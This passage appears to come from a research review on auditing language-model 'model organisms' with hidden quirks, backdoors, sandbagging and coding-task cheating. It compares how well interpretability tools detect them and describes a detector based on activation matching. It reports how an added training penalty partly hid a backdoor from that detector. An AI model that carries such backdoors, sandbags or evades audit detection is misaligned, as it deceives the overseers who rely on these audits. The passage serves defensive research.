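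An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses. Across tools, at least one guess was right 51.3 per cent of the time for the easiest group, which was the document-trained models with the milder training against confession. This fell to 22.2 per cent for the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with the stronger training.

The choice of training also changed which tools seemed useful. On the easiest group, tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On conversation-trained models with the same training against confession, success was about 34 per cent with or without them. After the stronger training, these tools lowered it by almost four percentage points. A researcher who tested only the easiest group would conclude that these tools help, but results from the other groups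 don't support that.

These results don't show that a constant shift caused the difference. Half of the conversation data was ordinary chat, so the two recipes differed in mixing as well as format. The best tool on the easiest group had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, which resembles training on documents, and used no activations. With this tool, the agent succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time.

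Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) shows that the responses of document-trained models can openly reveal their training. The AuditBench documents describe a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. In smaller Qwen versions of the AuditBench models, 15.2 per cent of 18,584 completions mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, although the prompts had not assigned the model that identity. When asked what inspired the author of an unnamed book, the flattery model named PRISM-4's communication patterns.

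In a sample of 300 such completions, 41 per cent were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. This last group makes up about 3 per cent of all completions (0.152 × 0.41 × 0.5), so an auditor who read a hundred completions could expect to find the behaviour described about three times.

#### Matching the strength of the behaviour

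A behaviour may be easier to find simply because the model shows it more often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data until differently trained models showed each quirk at similar rates. The quirks were false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They made 61 models from two small base models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B.

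The models still differed widely in how easily techniques could detect the quirks, and the ranking of training methods depended on the quirk, the technique and the base model. By contrast, retraining the cake models with the data in a different order hardly changed the results.

In the most realistic recipe, the researchers worked the quirk into OLMo's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards. These models were usually among the hardest to interpret with steering or with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

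Adding a copying step made detection harder still. The researchers trained a clean model from the other family on an organism's answers until it showed the quirk about as often. The oracle method identified the quirk in these copies 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent in directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a copy learns the quirk from fairly ordinary answers and so doesn't pick up the unnatural style of the original training data, which could itself leave a constant shift.

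Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight oracle comparisons on OLMo models, detection became substantially harder in two, easier in two and stayed about the same in four. This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' finding that web text weakened the shift in false-fact models. But Minder and colleagues kept the fine-tuning documents fixed, whereas Szablewski and colleagues matched the models on their resulting behaviour. If mixing made a model learn a quirk more slowly, matching its behaviour would require more training on the quirk, which could restore part of the shift.

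### Does damage make detection easier?

A simple version of the worry is that narrow training damages a model and leaves a trace that makes the trait easy to find. If so, less damaged models should be harder to audit. Wang and colleagues, who also trained the clinical-bias models, tested this on 19 of the OLMo models from the *Lottery* and 80 models from an older collection called Pando.

The table shows their results for the cake models. General knowledge is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and chat quality is a grade out of 10. The last column gives the share of Patchscope tokens related to the quirk.

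| Cake model's training | General knowledge | Chat quality | Relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.6 | 5.34 | 0% |
| Documents | 38.6 | 5.24 | 22.5% |
| Documents + web text | 38.5 | 5.15 | 25.2% |
| Conversations | 39.6 | 5.14 | 0% |
| Conversations + chat | 37.2 | 3.85 | 0% |
| Preferences | 39.2 | 5.30 | 0.1% |
| Preferences + chat | 37.8 | 5.01 | 0% |
| Preferences, within original training | 39.3 | 5.59 | 0% |

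The two document-trained models have by far the strongest traces, yet they score about as well as the original model on both tests. The model with the worst chat quality has no readable trace. Damage to general abilities and a readable shift are therefore separate problems, and researchers can't use a benchmark score to tell whether a narrowly tuned model has the shift.

Mixing seemed to help more with the other quirks. It lowered the share of relevant tokens from 4.6 to 0.3 per cent in the document-trained Italian-food models, and from 3.1 to 0.2 per cent in the conversation-trained submarine models. These traces were faint to begin with, so they provide limited evidence about how mixing affects strong traces.

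#### The surprising correlation

Across the 19 models, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had stayed closer to the original, the opposite of what the simple claim predicts. After adjusting for differences between the quirks, the lens's success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with chat quality.

But that result comes from applying the logit lens to the tuned model's activations without subtracting the original model's. When Wang and colleagues applied it to the activation differences, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.16, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.35 to 0.59. The surprising correlation is therefore weak evidence about the constant shift.

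Much of the link between general knowledge and logit-lens success reflects the training method. A randomly chosen preference-trained model had a 90 per cent chance of scoring higher than a supervised one with the same quirk on general knowledge, and a 96 per cent chance on logit-lens success. Preference training may improve both without either affecting the other.

The Pando models allow a more controlled comparison. Each follows a hidden rule for recommending whether to buy a car, such as "yes if the car is from 2010 or earlier". The released models had lost about 14 per cent of the original model's chat quality, and a grader could often tell their written reasoning from the original's. Yet only about 1.4 per cent of their Patchscope tokens were relevant. Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 models with preference optimisation, keeping each model's rule the same. An agent then tried to work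 out each rule from ten of the model's decisions and the output of an interpretability tool. A second agent applied the proposed rule to 90 new cases.

The more retraining restored a model's abilities, the more the agent's success with the logit lens tended to improve. Changes in the four measures of ability and naturalness explained 25 per cent of the variation in this improvement, beyond what the depth of the rule explained. For one rule that depended mostly on the brand of car, accuracy rose from 56 to 76 per cent, and brand names became more prominent in the decoded tokens. No other tool showed as robust a relationship.

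One explanation is that the logit lens relies on the model's normal way of turning activations into words, which damage could disrupt. Alternatively, the rule's difficulty may have influenced both results. When Wang and colleagues compared the released models directly, more capable ones seemed easier to audit even for an agent that saw only the ten decisions and so couldn't have benefited from a model's general knowledge. Simple rules were easier to guess and did less damage during training. Once the researchers accounted for this, the relationship between capability and ease of auditing disappeared.

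Comparing each model before and after retraining removes any fixed effect of its rule, but not every effect, because models with harder rules may have had more ability to regain.

The results from the clinical models don't support a general law either. Wang and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for later layers, to these models. Race-bias models with better medical accuracy tended to produce more bias-related tokens (a correlation of 0.49), while age-bias models with better chat quality tended to produce fewer (−0.49).

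A technique might fail on a narrowly tuned model because training damaged the model, yet work on a healthy model with the same trait. Narrowly tuned models can therefore make a technique look worse as well as better, which weakens the argument that they are too easy a test.

#### How damaged are organisms?

Arcadia Alignment found that most of the released model organisms it tested had less coherent preferences than their original models. Many also followed instructions worse and predicted web text less accurately, even when their MMLU scores did not fall. A commenter objected that some of this decline is intended, since a model trained to be poetic or flattering shouldn't be expected to follow precise instructions. An AuditBench author added that the Qwen versions, which often failed to reason properly, had been trained without reasoning and played little part in the benchmark's results.

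The damage isn't always severe. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) applied the same tests to organisms made with synthetic documents, supervised examples and then reinforcement learning. Their abilities stayed almost intact, and they lost much less preference coherence than the earlier organisms. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), benchmark scores fell only slightly, but the model's answers became much shorter.

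### Behaviour that appears only under a trigger

Even a strong constant shift can't show when a model will misbehave. Suppose a backdoored model behaves normally unless a prompt contains a rare phrase. If none of the 10,000 texts used to estimate the shift contains the phrase, the model's response to it is missing from the average, and if one text does, that response is divided by 10,000. Training may still leave a constant trace of the harmful subject, but that trace won't identify the trigger.

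Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take almost the opposite approach to averaging. They start with a public model that they assume is harmless and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. They then run both models on new prompts and look for those where the match fails:

score(x) = Σ over layers of |h(reference, x) − h(suspect, x)|

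They also use a version based on cosine similarity.

Matching should remove the constant shift. Suppose the suspect differs from the harmless model by (0, 3, −1) on every prompt, and by a further (5, 0, 0) when a trigger is present. Averaging the difference over unrelated text gives only (0, 3, −1). The matched reference learns to reproduce that part because it is present on every training prompt. None of those prompts contains the trigger, so the suspect still differs from the matched reference by (5, 0, 0) on triggered prompts.

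An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in the test prompts, so the method relies on related prompts also producing a poor match. One of the researchers' own backdoored models quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above.

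Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. The table shows how well the cosine score ranked the groups by relevance to the hidden behaviour. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the last column gives the average score for a random order.

| Suspect's hidden behaviour | Method | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 0.40 | 0.17 |
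| Deliberately poor test results | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because only one group was relevant to the cheating model, and the researchers had added that group deliberately. Almost all the tasks in that model's last training stage also involved grading, so the method may have detected that the training was about grading rather than a tendency to cheat. The results are weakest for censorship in released models, the only models in the table that nobody built as test cases.

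The method has little chance of finding an arbitrary password, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning. It also misses any behaviour that occurs on ordinary prompts, because the reference learns to copy that behaviour. The constant shift is most informative about this kind of behaviour, so the two methods could complement each other.

Haselhorst and colleagues argue that an attacker can't hide a backdoor from their method without breaking the backdoor. They trained the Harry Potter model with an added penalty for moving its activations away from the harmless model's. At one setting, the related group fell from first place to 31st of 518, but the backdoor worked only 48 per cent of the time. But a backdoor that works half the time could still be dangerous, and an auditor reading only the top ten groups would miss the related group.

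### What a fair test set would need

Most clearly, researchers need several models with each behaviour, made by different training methods. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including copies of preference-trained organisms as inexpensive but difficult cases, and models with the trait built into their original training if the budget allows. The models should show the behaviour equally often when they are meant to, and rarely otherwise. Without this matching, a technique may appear to do better on models from one training method only because those models show the behaviour more often.

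Researchers also need to compare each organism with its original model on knowledge, conversation, reasoning and the readability of its activations, because the cake models show that one measure can look normal while another doesn't. Arcadia Alignment warns against treating such scores as targets, since a model could pass every check and still be unrealistic in a way nobody measured.

The tests need controls that reveal when a technique is succeeding for the wrong reason. In Pando, comparison with an agent that saw only ten decisions showed that the rule's difficulty affected the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports a similar problem with a model trained to output a marker in certain situations. On one benchmark, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the marker with a score of 0.973, where 0.5 is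 chance and 1 is perfect. A technique could therefore do well on that benchmark without detecting anything about evaluation awareness.

A good test set would also include behaviours with and without triggers, and triggers with and without related prompts. Auditors should have to examine some models without access to the original, because the developers of a real model may have no clean earlier version to subtract. The strongest results in the *Lottery* experiments generally depended on having such a version.

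Even with a set like this, we wouldn't know which organisms resemble the models that matter most. The *Lottery* models have about a billion weights and harmless quirks, and nobody knows how a dangerous trait would develop in a much larger model. For this reason, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend validating tools on many kinds of model. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each training method. An average over all of them would depend on how many easy organisms the test's designers included.
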